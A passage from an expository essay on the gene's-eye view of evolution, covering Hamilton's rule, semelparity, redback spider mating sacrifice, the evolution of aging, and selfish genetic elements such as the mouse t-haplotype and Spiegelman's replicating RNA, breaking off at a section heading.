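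The complaint is right that no experiment could refute the sentence, because it is a mathematical result that the type with the higher constant f takes over. Estimating f from a type's spread and then using the high f to explain that spread would explain nothing. But a biologist can find f in other ways. With the chemical that slows copying present, the doubling times of Spiegelman's two RNA strands correspond to growth rates of 0.169 and 0.347 per minute. If a chemist times the strands in separate tubes, the equation gives a forecast for a mixture, and the forecast can fail, for instance if one strand interferes with the other. Majerus's counts of missing moths are similarly independent evidence for why the dark allele declined.

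Much of the rest of the theory could also be refuted by evidence. It holds that organisms differ in ways they pass on, that alleles last long enough for small advantages to add up, and that most complex traits spread because they helped the alleles behind them, not because they helped the species. Hamilton tested a claim of this kind with the sex ratios of wasps, which could have differed from what he predicted.

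In the tautology, "behaves in such a way as to increase its own survival chances" refers to a gene's effects, such as a pale wing. The claim that things that try to survive will tend to survive is about motives, and it is not true by definition, because trying can fail or use too many resources. It is also a mistake to conclude that whatever has survived must have been trying to, since passive DNA persists without any influence on its own chances.

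### Bookkeeping and causes

The most persistent objection to the gene's-eye view starts from the fact that the equation tracks shares of types. It holds that gene frequencies reflect the results of selection, while organisms produce those results by living, breeding and dying. The American paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould made an early version of this objection in his 1977 essay "Caring Groups and Selfish Genes". He argued that selection cannot "see" single genes because a predator or a cold winter acts on a whole animal. Selection could act on genes one by one only if each gene built its own piece of the body, and bodies do not develop like that. He later accused the view of confusing bookkeeping with causality.

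Dawkins replied that selection needs only genetic differences that cause differences in traits. No word in a recipe corresponds to a crumb of the cake, but if two recipes differ in one word, that word can account for the difference between the cakes. In the same way, a gene can be "for" long legs without building a leg, if replacing it with its rival makes legs shorter. In Hull's terms, much of the rest of Gould's argument is about interactors, while Dawkins was asking about replicators.

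Several biologists had argued that because selection can always be described with coefficients attached to single genes, it is simplest to think that all selection is for or against single genes. Sober and Lewontin (1982), in *Artifact, Cause and Genic Selection*, answered that these coefficients can be artifacts of the calculation. In the earlier case, AA and aa individuals have 0.8 times the fitness of Aa individuals. If A makes up a tenth of the alleles and mating is random, A has an average fitness of 0.98 and a has 0.82. If A makes up nine tenths, the two values are reversed. A has gone from strongly favored to strongly disfavored, although individuals with each pair of alleles survive as well as before. The fitness of A alone is an average that changes with the makeup of the population.

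Dawkins compared the selection of genes to a rowing coach who keeps shuffling his oarsmen into new crews and picks those who are most often in winning boats. Some oarsmen speak only English and others only German, and mixed crews row badly because they cannot coordinate. If most of the oarsmen speak English at the start, the coach will end up with an all-English-speaking crew, although he judged each rower individually. Dawkins concluded that selecting genes one at a time can produce sets of genes that work well together. Critics can accept this and still point out that speaking English helped a rower only because of who else was in the boat.

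The philosophers Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher gave the most developed defense in "The Return of the Gene" (1988). They treated the other allele at the same place as part of the gene's surroundings. Allele A then has a fitness of 0.8 when paired with another A and 1.0 when paired with an a, and neither figure changes as A becomes more common. Averaging the two is as reasonable as averaging a dark moth's fitness over sooty and clean trees. Sterelny and Kitcher held that selection can always be described in terms of genes, but that other descriptions are usually adequate too.

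The defense shows that a description of selection in terms of genes can be complete. It gives less support to the claim that genes are the causes, because a biologist has to know that mixed pairs of alleles make healthier bodies before dividing A's surroundings in this way. The two descriptions predict the same allele frequencies, so counting alleles cannot decide between them. According to Godfrey-Smith, the long discussion never produced a consensus. Lloyd reports that philosophers have argued less about interactors since pluralism like Sterelny and Kitcher's became influential, because such pluralism implies that the whole argument was a mistake.

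Dawkins opened *The Extended Phenotype* by comparing the gene's view to the Necker cube, a line drawing that the eye can see as facing either of two ways. He presented the gene's view as another way of seeing facts that biologists already accepted. He later called this comparison too cautious, in the 1989 edition of *The Selfish Gene*, because a new way of seeing can lead to discoveries that the old one would not.

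The evolutionary biologist J. Arvid Ågren defends a similar position in *The Gene's-Eye View of Evolution* (2021), a history and assessment of the approach. He writes that it remains controversial, but that many evolutionary biologists still consider it indispensable as a tool for finding hypotheses. It is most useful where the interests of genes and bodies differ, as with stretches of DNA that spread while harming the organisms that carry them. A biologist who asked only what benefits the organism would have had no reason to look for such DNA.

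## When genes build bodies that preserve themselves, and when they do not

Most animals have traits that help them stay alive. Their wounds heal, hunger makes them look for food, and many of them flee from predators. The gene's-eye view explains this easily, since a dead animal usually produces no more copies of its alleles. But it follows from the replicator equation that selection removes caution that prevents more copies of an allele than it adds. This count has to include copies passed on through relatives with the same allele as well as through the animal's own young.

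### Hamilton's rule

W. D. Hamilton published the calculation in 1964. Suppose an animal's act leaves it with c fewer offspring and gives a relative b more. Their relatedness, r, is the chance that the relative inherited the same copy of an allele from a recent common ancestor. For full siblings r is 1/2, because a parent passes on one of its two alleles at random. For half-siblings it is 1/4, and for first cousins 1/8.

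Take a rare allele that causes the act, and an animal with one copy of it. Each of its offspring has a chance of 1/2 of inheriting that copy, so the act loses c/2 copies. The relative carries the allele with probability r, and each of its extra offspring then inherits it with probability 1/2, so the act gains rb/2 copies. The allele spreads if the gain exceeds the loss, which means

rb > c.

This is Hamilton's rule. It seems to break down when the allele is common, because unrelated animals then carry it too, and helping anyone at all should produce more copies. But help to unrelated animals also benefits the rival alleles. To see this in a simple case, let each individual carry one copy of the gene, and let p be the allele's share of the population. The recipient carries the allele with probability r + (1 − r)p. The act therefore changes the number of copies by b[r + (1 − r)p] − c, while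 it changes the size of the population by b − c. The allele's share rises if the first figure is larger than p times the second, which simplifies to

(1 − p)(rb − c) > 0.

The condition is still rb > c, however common the allele is.

Now suppose an animal can save some of its full siblings by dying. Each sibling would otherwise die, and if saved could expect as many future offspring as the animal could. If we count that number as 1, c is 1. Saving three siblings gives an rb of 3 × 1/2, or 1.5, so an allele for doing so spreads. Saving one gives 0.5, so the allele declines. Saving two is the break-even point, where rb equals c.

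The result depends on circumstances as well as kinship. If each of the three siblings has an even chance of surviving without help, b falls to 1.5 and rb to 0.75, so selection no longer favors the sacrifice. An old animal that can expect only 0.4 as many offspring as its sibling gives up less by dying, so selection then favors the sacrifice even if it saves only one sibling. The rule predicts that the strength of self-preservation varies with an animal's age, the danger it faces and which animals are nearby.

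A honeybee worker that stings a mammal shows how low c can be. The barbs of her sting catch in the skin, and the sting tears out of her abdomen with its venom sac, which keeps pumping. She dies soon afterwards. Workers do not mate, and although they can lay unfertilized eggs that would develop into males, other workers eat most of these. A worker therefore has almost no offspring to lose, while a raid on the nest can destroy the queen and the young that the workers are raising. Since a queen mates with a dozen or so males, most of her daughters are half-sisters. Kinship among the workers is therefore not unusually close, and selection favors the sacrifice mainly because c is so low.

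### Breeding once

The male honeybee also dies from mating, because part of his abdomen tears off. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez (2026), in *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals*, reviewed species like the honeybee, in which one or both sexes breed in a single episode and then die. Biologists have reported this pattern in only about 5,000 of the million named animal species, or 0.5 percent.

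A model by the ecologists Eric Charnov and William Schaffer shows when breeding once can pay. Suppose that one type lays B₁ eggs and dies, while another lays B₂ eggs each season and has a chance a of surviving to the next. If an egg has a chance j of becoming a breeding adult by the next season, the first type multiplies by jB₁ per season and the second by jB₂ + a. Breeding once wins if

B₁ > B₂ + a/j.

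Suppose one egg in a hundred reaches adulthood. If half of the adults could survive to breed again, a type that dies after breeding once must lay more than 50 extra eggs to make up for it. If only 2 percent could survive, it must lay more than two extra eggs.

Pacific salmon fit this pattern. They swim from the sea to the upper reaches of rivers to spawn, and few would survive to make the journey twice. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez report that salmon and trout species that breed once use more than 70 percent of their energy reserves to reproduce, while related species that breed repeatedly use less than 60 percent. The biologists Bernard Crespi and Roderick Teo compared 19 species and populations and found that fish that make long, risky migrations and breed once laid the largest eggs. Freshwater fish that travel only short distances laid smaller eggs and bred more than once.

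The salmon die through a hormonal sequence that their own genes control, not simply from exhaustion. Something similar happens to the males of *Antechinus*, a genus of small Australian marsupials. At about 11 months old, these males spend a few days mating, with single copulations lasting 12 to 14 hours. Their stress hormones then rise out of control, their immune systems collapse, and all of them die within two to three weeks unless they have been castrated.

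Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez attribute the deaths of *Antechinus* males after mating to competition over fertilization. Females mate with several males, and a male that puts all his effort into long copulations fathers more of the young. An earlier comparison of 52 marsupial species supports this explanation, since males were less likely to survive after mating in species with more signs of such competition. The danger of a second year cannot be the whole explanation, because *Antechinus* females share the males' nests and home ranges, yet can live for two years and breed twice.

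Reproduction that exhausts a parent does not always kill it. The Antarctic sea star *Neosmilaster georgianus* uses up its energy stores while brooding its young for months, then takes two years to rebuild those stores before breeding again. This strategy works because few adults die in the meantime.

### The redback spider

The male Australian redback spider, a relative of the black widow, puts himself in position to be eaten while he mates. According to the website of the University of Toronto Scarborough, where the biologist Maydianne Andrade has her laboratory, he stands on the female's abdomen and inserts one of his two palps, the organs that transfer sperm. A few seconds later he pivots on it into a headstand and flips over, so that his abdomen lands directly above her fangs. In about 65 percent of matings, the female starts to eat him while he is still transferring sperm.

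Andrade proposed that the somersault is an adaptation. In *Risky mate search and male self-sacrifice in redback spiders*, she argues that an eaten male gains more from this mating than he loses in later ones, since many males die while searching for a mate. She measured the gain in a 1996 experiment, which the biologist Douglas Futuyma describes in a textbook passage reproduced on the web page *Redback Spiders and the Meaning of Life*. She presented females with two males in succession, timed the copulations and determined which male had fathered the young. Females that ate the first male were less likely to mate again, and when they did not, he fathered all of the offspring. When a female mated with both males, the second fathered a larger share if she ate him than if he survived.

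Andrade's laboratory estimates that eaten males gain about twice the paternity of males that survive mating. If a survivor's paternity from one mating is 1 and he has a chance m of a second, equally good mating, he can expect 1 + m, which is less than the eaten male's 2 unless he is certain to mate again. According to *Why sexual suicide benefits male spiders*, only 20 percent of male redbacks ever mate. On these figures, a male that avoided being eaten would expect to father fewer offspring. Other researchers have shown with a model that competition over paternity can favor the sacrifice even when male survival is not low.

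Researchers are less certain why eaten males father more young. These males copulate for longer, 25 minutes on average against 11, but they probably don't transfer much more sperm as a result. In *Pattern of sperm transfer in redback spiders*, Snow and Andrade (2004) interrupted copulations after 5, 10 or 20 minutes and found that most of the sperm passes in the first five. They suggest that the female may favor some males' sperm, or that other substances in the ejaculate matter.

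The effect on later mating is also in doubt. *Sexual and nonsexual cannibalism have different effects on offspring performance* (Boisseau, Wilder and Barry, 2016) compared 16 females that ate their mate during copulation, 14 that ate a different, dead male three days earlier, and 25 that ate no male. It found no difference in how receptive the females were to a new suitor introduced within a week. The groups were small and each female had mated only once, with a single palp, so the result does not overturn Andrade's. The study also found that the young of females that ate their mates during copulation survived better and grew faster, which would give the father another benefit.

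Male redbacks do not somersault when they mate with females that are one molt short of adulthood, according to *Alternative mating tactics in brown widow spiders*. A male that always tried to save himself, or always somersaulted onto the female's fangs, would leave fewer descendants than one whose behavior depended on the situation.

### Why bodies wear out

Most animals neither die after one burst of reproduction nor live indefinitely. George Williams disliked the explanation that they age to make room for their successors, and in 1957 he published a different one, building on an argument from the British biologist Peter Medawar's *An Unsolved Problem of Biology* (1952).

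Medawar pointed out that accidents, predators and disease would kill animals even if they never aged, so fewer are alive at each later age and selection against harmful effects at that age is weaker. If a fifth of adults die each year, whatever their age, and the survivors always breed equally well, the share of an adult's expected offspring that arrives after x years is 0.8ˣ. An allele that kills its carriers 10 years into adulthood therefore reduces their expected offspring by about 11 percent. One that kills at 20 years reduces them by about 1.2 percent, and one that kills at 30 by about 0.1 percent. Mutation keeps producing harmful alleles, and selection removes those that act late so slowly that they accumulate.

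Williams added that such alleles can also spread because they have benefits earlier in life. If the allele that kills at 20 years also raises fertility by 2 percent, its carriers have 1.02 × 0.988, or about 1.008, times as many offspring as others. The allele spreads until no member of the species lives past 20. In a species where only 5 percent of adults die each year, the same early death would reduce expected offspring by about 36 percent, and selection would eliminate the allele.

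Williams therefore predicted that animals with safer lives would age more slowly. Birds and bats fit the prediction, since they generally live much longer than ground-dwelling mammals of the same size. But David Reznick and his colleagues reported in 2004 that Trinidadian guppies from streams with dangerous predators lived longer in the laboratory than guppies from safer streams. By thinning out a population, predators also leave more food for the survivors, an effect the simple calculation does not include.

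A salmon's death comes with the reproductive effort that selection favored, whereas much of aging is damage that selection was too weak to prevent or a side effect of traits that helped earlier in life. In both cases, a body lasts about as long as its survival has helped its genes make copies.

### What selection favors and what animals want

Hamilton's rule and the calculations about aging describe which alleles spread, but animals do not have to work them out. The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides wrote in 1992 that individual organisms "are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". They reasoned that selection cannot adjust an individual's behavior to suit a particular situation. It can only favor dispositions that worked well on average in the past, and the animal acts on those dispositions whether or not they still work.

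The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky opened *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) with their sentence and illustrated it with the human taste for sugar and fat. Fifty thousand years ago, he writes, these were the scarcest of the important foods, and a liking for them led people to calories. Calories are now so plentiful in rich countries that they do harm, yet ice cream still tastes good. If taste maximized fitness, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, people with too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to enjoy lettuce and lose their appetite for cheeseburgers.

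Contraception is a clearer case, because the people who use it understand its effect. Sexual desire spread because sex led to children, but many people now use contraception to satisfy the desire without having children. If they were trying to maximize their fitness, they would avoid contraception, and men would compete to donate to sperm banks. Selection still continues, so if some people inherit dispositions that lead to more children even where contraception is available, those dispositions will become more common. That takes generations, and the result might be a stronger wish for children or only less careful use of contraception.

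The gap between what a behavior achieves and what guides it also exists in much simpler animals. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses plankton that move up and down in the water each day. They respond mainly to light, but the benefit of moving probably comes from something associated with light, such as avoiding predators. He also describes the hunting spider *Portia*, which takes detours around obstacles to reach prey it can no longer see. It appears to plan, but experiments show that it follows a simple rule based on horizontal lines in its field of view.

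A survival drive could be a collection of separate responses to pain, hunger, heights or sudden movement that keep an animal alive without it aiming to survive. These responses would be useful where the dangers resemble the ones that shaped them, but could fail elsewhere.

### Organisms as agents

Biologists nevertheless often write as if animals were pursuing fitness. For example, they say worker honeybees eat one another's eggs because they want the queen's offspring reared instead. Okasha thinks a honeybee's nervous system is too simple for this to be literally true, and that "want" here refers to the behavior's evolutionary function. He sees a risk that readers will mistake the function for the bee's motive, but he defends the usage, and in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) he sets out when it is legitimate.

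Okasha's first condition concerns what is described as an agent. He accepts treating an evolved organism as an agent, but thinks that treating natural selection itself as an agent that chooses among designs often leads to confusion.

To describe an organism as an agent, Okasha also requires "unity of purpose", which means that its traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, enhancing its fitness. Traits can each have their own function without this unity, but a goal belongs to the whole organism. Unity fails in an ant infected with the lancet liver fluke. Most of the ant's behavior serves its own reproduction or that of its colony, but every evening the fluke makes it climb a blade of grass and clamp itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it and so complete the parasite's life cycle. A biologist who treated the ant as a single agent would misunderstand the climb. Genes that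 spread while harming their carriers also break this unity. Okasha argues that organisms usually suppress such conflicts well enough for the agent description to capture a real pattern.

Even then, Okasha does not think theory guarantees that organisms maximize fitness. The mathematical models that yield this result rely on assumptions that do not always hold, so he concludes that the claim needs evidence case by case. In a review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, the philosopher Robert A. Wilson finds the unity condition too loose to settle much. A strict reading would exclude almost every organism, since few are free of internal conflict. But if unity is a matter of degree, biologists cannot use the condition to decide when they must switch from speaking of an organism's goals to speaking of its genes' goals. He adds that we treat people as agents even though they are also disunified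 in many ways.

Despite this dispute, the redback male remains a good example of an agent in Okasha's sense, because his courtship, copulation and somersault all contribute to fathering young. Survival and reproduction conflict in his case, although biologists often call "survival and reproduction" the goal of an organism, as if the two always went together. An observer who assumed that he was trying to survive would predict the wrong behavior.

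## Genes that spread while harming their carriers

The redback male's somersault often kills him, but it helps all his genes spread, because they travel in the same sperm. Selfish genetic elements are stretches of DNA that instead increase their own transmission while reducing the transmission of other genes in the same organism, and they often harm the organism's health. They are the most direct evidence for the words "regardless of its other traits" in the spreading claim.

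*The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) describes two main kinds of genes that spread while harming their carriers. Transposable elements multiply by inserting extra copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome. Meiotic drivers get into more than the usual half of an organism's eggs, sperm or spores by disabling or outcompeting those that lack them. "Drive" here means biased transmission and implies no motive, unlike in "survival drive".

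### Poison and antidote in mouse sperm

The best-known driver in mammals is the t-haplotype of the house mouse, a variant of about a third of chromosome 17 that passes from parent to offspring as a single block. In a male with one normal copy of the chromosome and one t copy, meiosis puts each copy into half of the sperm, yet 90 to 100 percent of his offspring inherit the t. Females with one t copy pass it to the usual half of their offspring.

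The bias arises as the sperm develop. Bridges of cytoplasm connect the developing cells, so proteins can pass between them. Several genes on the t, called distorters, disturb the signals that control the sperm's tail, probably in all the cells. Another t gene, the responder, produces an altered enzyme that partly corrects the fault. The responder becomes active late and its product stays in the cell that made it, so only the t sperm benefit. According to *Bypassing Mendel's First Law*, a review of such cases in mammals, the + sperm move vigorously but make little progress, which gives the t sperm an advantage in reaching the egg. *The Nucleoside Diphosphate Kinase Gene Nme3 Acts as Quantitative Trait Locus* notes that the t sperm are no better than those of a male without the t, so the t gains only by harming the sperm that lack it.

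The arrangement would fail if the distorters and the responder were separated, because a chromosome with distorters alone would disable the sperm that carried it. Presgraves and colleagues describe five inversions, stretches of the t that run in the opposite direction from the normal chromosome. These keep the two chromosomes from exchanging pieces during meiosis. But the inversions also keep harmful mutations in the t, and most versions now contain one that kills any embryo with two copies of it.

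### How common a lethal gene can become

In *Male Segregation Ratio Advantage as a Factor in Maintaining Lethal Alleles* (1957), Bruck weighed the t's advantage in sperm against the embryo deaths it causes. Suppose that 95 percent of a carrier male's working sperm contain the t and that every mouse leaves two offspring. A female carrier then passes the t to one of them on average, and a male carrier to 1.9. While the t is rare, carriers almost never mate with each other, so almost no embryos die and the number of carriers grows by about 45 percent per generation. A t that starts in one mouse in a thousand reaches half the population in about 20 generations.

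The growth slows as carriers begin to meet. Let H be the share of adults with one t, and assume that mice mate at random. A share H/2 of the eggs then contains the t, and a share mH of the working sperm. The share of embryos with two copies is mH²/2, and these die. The share with exactly one copy is H/2 + mH − mH². Among the survivors, the share of carriers in the next generation is

H′ = (H/2 + mH − mH²) / (1 − mH²/2).

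At equilibrium H′ equals H. Dividing by H and rearranging gives H² − 2H + 2 − 1/m = 0, and the solution below 1 is

H = 1 − √((1 − m)/m).

| Fraction of sperm with the t (m) | Adults carrying it | Embryos that die |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no drive) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.90 | 67% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 28% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 40% |

Without drive, selection would keep a gene that kills embryos with two copies near zero frequency, and new mutations would supply the few copies that remained. If carrier males instead pass the gene to 95 percent of their embryos, 77 percent of adults carry it, and more than a quarter of all embryos die because of it.

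### Why fewer wild mice carry the t

Wild mice carry the t much less often than the formula predicts. Manser, Lindholm and colleagues (2011) report in *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* that the t is usually found on 5 to 15 percent of copies of chromosome 17, so 10 to 30 percent of mice are carriers. They sampled 2,177 pups from a free-living population in a barn near Zurich between 2003 and 2008. The t became rarer there, even though female carriers lived longer than other females.

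Manser and colleagues proposed that the t declined because many females mate with more than one male. A carrier's + sperm mostly fail, so he has only 1/(2m) times as many working sperm as a normal male, or 56 percent when m is 0.9. This puts him at a disadvantage when another male's sperm compete for the same eggs. In their model, this shortage alone reduced the share of carriers by only about 20 percent, even if every female mated twice. The share fell further only if the carrier's remaining sperm were also worse competitors.

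The same group later found support for the idea in *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population* (Manser, König and Lindholm, 2020). Of 682 litters, 47 percent had more than one father. Carrier males did particularly badly in sperm competition, and the t became less common over four and a half years. The t gains its advantage among one male's sperm through damage that handicaps him when his sperm compete with another male's.

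### A chromosome that destroys its companions

In wasps, unfertilized eggs develop into males, with one set of chromosomes, and fertilized eggs into females, with two. Some males of the parasitic wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*, whose females may adjust their broods as Hamilton predicted, also carry a more extreme selfish element, a small extra chromosome called paternal sex ratio (PSR). Aldrich and Ferree (2017), in *Genome Silencing and Elimination*, call PSR an extreme example of a genome parasite.

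PSR enters the egg with the father's five ordinary chromosomes. Aldrich, Leibholz and colleagues (2017), in *A 'selfish' B chromosome induces genome elimination by disrupting the histone code*, found that PSR alters the proteins that package the father's DNA, which then fails to form chromosomes at the embryo's first division. The embryo loses that DNA but keeps PSR. With only its mother's set of ordinary chromosomes, an embryo that would have become female becomes male. This helps PSR spread, because only males transmit it, through their sperm. When researchers silenced one PSR gene in the testes of carrier males, many of the males fathered some daughters.

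A male with PSR can have many sons, but none inherits any of his ordinary chromosomes. In each generation PSR destroys the genes that built its carrier and passes into a body built by another set of genes.

PSR can spread from rarity only if females fertilize more than half of their eggs, assuming that each female mates once, at random, and fertilizes a share x of her eggs. Every mating produces 1 − x ordinary sons per egg, and a mating with a PSR male adds x sons that carry PSR. While PSR is rare, its share among males is therefore multiplied by x/(1 − x) each generation. If x is 0.8, that share quadruples each generation at first and settles at (2x − 1)/x, or 75 percent. The population would then produce a quarter as many daughters as before.

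In some natural populations, only 6 to 11 percent of males carry PSR. Hamilton's account of these wasps suggests one reason. Females that lay alone in a host fertilize most of their eggs, which favors PSR, but their offspring mate with one another before leaving the host. If a PSR male fathered the whole brood, all the offspring are male, so they have no females to mate with and cannot pass PSR on.

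### DNA that spreads within the genome

Transposable elements can spread without disabling their rivals. The American geneticist Barbara McClintock discovered them in maize in the 1940s. Some cut themselves out of a chromosome and insert themselves elsewhere, while others leave the original in place and insert a copy.

Extra copies help an element spread when its carriers reproduce sexually. Suppose an element sits on one chromosome and, in every germ cell, adds a copy to an unrelated chromosome. A quarter of the eggs or sperm then contain neither copy, so 75 percent of offspring inherit the element instead of 50 percent. It spreads while rare as long as carriers have more than two thirds of the fitness of non-carriers. Real elements insert copies much less often. With one new copy per thousand germ cells, the advantage falls to about 0.05 percent, so the element can spread only if it lowers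 its carriers' fitness by less than that. In a lineage that reproduces by cloning, every offspring inherits the element anyway, so extra copies bring no advantage.

In 1980 *Nature* published two consecutive articles that applied this reasoning to a puzzle about the amount of DNA in cells. Some salamanders and lilies have up to 20 times as much DNA as humans, but few biologists believed that they needed 20 times as many genes. In one article, W. Ford Doolittle and Carmen Sapienza objected to explaining all DNA by its benefit to the organism. They wrote that "cells themselves are environments in which DNA sequences can replicate, mutate, and so evolve" (quoted in White 2012, *Quote of the day*). A sequence that becomes better at persisting inside cells needs no other explanation, even if it has no effect on the body. Doolittle and Sapienza said that the only "function" (their quotation marks)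 of such DNA is self-preservation.

The companion article, *Selfish DNA* (Orgel and Crick, 1980), defined selfish DNA as DNA that spreads by forming additional copies of itself within the genome and makes no specific contribution to the organism's traits. Leslie Orgel and Francis Crick compared it to a "not-too-harmful parasite" and explained why selection removes it so slowly. If a useless stretch of 1,000 letters in a genome of a billion reduced fitness in proportion to its length, the disadvantage would be one in a million. By the formula that gave 920 generations for a 1 percent advantage, reducing the share of the population that carries the stretch from 99 percent to 1 percent would take about 9 million generations. In small populations, chance would matter more than such a small disadvantage. Selection becomes effective when the amount of useless DNA is comparable to the amount of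 useful DNA.

Nearly half of the human genome consists of transposable elements or their recognizable remains, while less than 2 percent codes for protein. The first complete human sequence, published in 2022, was about 54 percent repetitive, counting other repeated sequences too. The element L1 has roughly 500,000 copies, but only about 100 in any one person can still insert new copies. Alu elements are about 300 letters long and have more than a million copies. They have no protein genes, so they spread by using L1's proteins.

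Most insertions do little harm, but in 1988 the geneticist Haig Kazazian and his colleagues reported that new L1 insertions had disabled a blood-clotting gene in two unrelated patients with hemophilia. Insertions can also become useful. Orgel and Crick expected organisms to occasionally find uses for selfish DNA, perhaps in controlling other genes, and Presgraves and colleagues write that some elements now perform essential functions. But an element's usefulness today does not show that it spread for that reason, as Williams argued about the fox's paws.

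### What holds selfish elements back

The deaths of embryos limit the t, and the metabolic burden of extra DNA limits transposable elements. Other genes in the same body also act against them. A gene on another chromosome gains nothing from the t's spread but loses copies when embryos die. If both parents carry the t and m is 0.95, 47.5 percent of their embryos die. A suppressor gene in the father that restored m to 0.5 would cut this to 25 percent, so its carriers would leave more surviving young. In 1971 the American biologist Egbert Leigh compared the genome to a parliament whose members each pursue their own interests but combine against one that harms the rest. Such suppression may explain why meiosis is usually fair. Genes close to a driver don't gain from suppressing it, because they are usually inherited with it and benefit when it spreads.

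Presgraves and colleagues describe a well-understood suppressor in the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*. A gene called *Dox*, on the X chromosome, disrupts the development of Y-carrying sperm, so more than 80 percent of a male's offspring are daughters. Fisher's sex-ratio argument implies that any gene off the X that restores sons will spread, because scarce sons have more young on average than daughters. The suppressor, *Nmy*, arose from a duplicate of *Dox*. It produces small RNAs that match and silence *Dox*, and the bias is now rarely visible in these flies. Nobody has found a suppressor of the t in wild mice, although the t is probably more than a million years old, and Presgraves and colleagues don't know why.

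Selection between groups may also hold selfish elements back. Males that inherit two different versions of the t often survive but are sterile, and a small group in which all the males are sterile dies out. Lewontin modeled this process in 1962, and Williams accepted the t as the only convincing case of selection between groups. The evidence since then has been mixed. Manser and colleagues ruled out the population's division into small groups as a cause of the t's decline in their barn. They also cite data showing that the t is less common in larger populations, whereas selection between groups should remove it from small ones.

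A driver also loses its advantage once every chromosome of its kind carries it, because no rival chromosomes are left for it to disable. Presgraves and colleagues conclude that mutations will eventually destroy such a driver unless it changes in a way that lets it drive again.

### Copying speed alone

In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) removed most of these restraints by taking a replicator out of its organism. They began with the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. This RNA carries genes for the virus's protein coat and for part of replicase, the enzyme that copies the RNA. They put the RNA in a tube with purified replicase and the building blocks of RNA, some of them radioactive so that they could measure new strands. In this tube, a strand could be copied without encoding a coat or an enzyme.

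After 20 minutes at 35 °C, they moved 0.02 ml of the mixture into a fresh tube holding 0.25 ml, and repeated this 74 times. Each transfer diluted the RNA about twelvefold, so any type of strand that multiplied less than twelvefold between transfers became rarer. They shortened the interval in steps, to 15 minutes from the 14th transfer and eventually to 5 minutes from the 53rd, to keep favoring the strands that were copied fastest.

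After the fourth transfer, the tubes no longer produced RNA that could infect bacteria. By the 74th, the strands had lost 83 percent of their length. They had kept the sequences that the enzyme recognizes, whereas random fragments cannot complete the copying process. They produced new RNA 2.6 times as fast by weight as the original, and since each strand was only 17 percent as long, the number of strands grew about 15 times as fast. Mills and colleagues took this faster growth as a sign that the strands had become more efficient at working with the enzyme, as well as shorter.

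Selection for copying speed removed the genes that had let the virus live outside the test tube. A strand with a coat gene took longer to copy, and the coat was useless without bacteria to infect. The faster strands could persist only where someone supplied the enzyme that copied them.

These elements show that a replicator can spread without benefiting its carrier. Its other traits still affect how far it spreads, since the lethality of the t keeps it from reaching every mouse. The t, PSR, Alu elements and Spiegelman's strands have no drives, for survival or anything else, because they are lengths of DNA or RNA that cannot pursue goals. Orgel and Crick used quotation marks when they wrote that selfish sequences "attempt" to subvert the cell's controls.

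## Conditions under which the best copier fails to spread

In Spiegelman's tubes, the strands that the enzyme copied fastest took over, as the replicator equation predicts. That prediction is a theorem that holds only under certain conditions. The population must be large enough for luck to average out. Each type must grow in proportion to its own numbers, at a rate that does not depend on which rivals are present. Copying must be accurate enough to preserve a good type. If any of these conditions fails, the fastest copier may stay rare or die out.

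### Luck

A better allele usually starts as one copy in one body, which may die before it breeds. Fisher analyzed this problem in 1922. As *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* explains, he realized that one can follow the carriers of a very rare allele separately from the rest of the population. Suppose that each carrier leaves a random number of carrier offspring, averaging 1 + s, where 1 is the average for everyone else. Let P be the chance that the line from a single carrier never dies out. The line dies out only if the lines of all the offspring do, and if offspring numbers follow the Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent chance events, this gives

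1 − P = e^(−(1 + s)P).

For small s the solution is close to 2s, a rule of thumb named after the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. An allele with a 1 percent advantage has a P of 0.0197, so about 98 in 100 such alleles disappear despite their advantage. For a 10 percent advantage, P is 0.176, somewhat less than the 0.2 that 2s gives. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* checked the rule by simulating a population of 250,000, with 200,000 runs for each value of s, and also found that P was close to 2s when s was small and fell further below it as s increased.

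A beneficial allele is less likely to spread if a few parents produce most of the young. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives its chance of success as 2s/ρ², where s is the allele's selective advantage and ρ² is the variance in the number of offspring. This variance is about 1 when offspring numbers follow a Poisson distribution. With a variance of 4, an allele with a 1 percent advantage has a 1 in 200 chance of success.

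A beneficial new allele is also less likely to spread if it is recessive. In a population of dark moths, a new recessive allele for pale color would gain nothing until two carriers produced a pale moth. *Selective sweeps for recessive alleles and for other modes of dominance* (2010) restates the geneticist Motoo Kimura's formula for the chance that a new allele spreads through the whole population. By this formula, an allele with a 1 percent advantage in a population of 10,000 has a chance of about 0.08 percent if it is recessive and about 2 percent if it is dominant.

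The risk of losing a better copier by chance falls as its copies accumulate. Once an allele with a 1 percent advantage has reached 200 copies, its chance of being lost is only about 2 percent. Mutation may also produce the same allele repeatedly, and after 150 separate appearances the chance that at least one has become established is about 95 percent. In a large population, chance therefore often delays the spread of a better copier but does not prevent it.

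In a small population, luck can even put the worse copier in its place. Another of Kimura's formulas, given in *The look-ahead effect of phenotypic mutations* (2007), covers a population of N individuals with one copy of the gene each. A single new allele takes over the whole population with probability

P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

In a population with 50 copies of a gene, a new allele with a 1 percent advantage has a 3.1 percent chance of taking over, and one with a 1 percent disadvantage has a 1.2 percent chance. A new allele that makes no difference has a 1 in 50 chance, or 2 percent. In a population with 1,000 copies, the disadvantageous allele has practically no chance.

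### Growth that is not exponential

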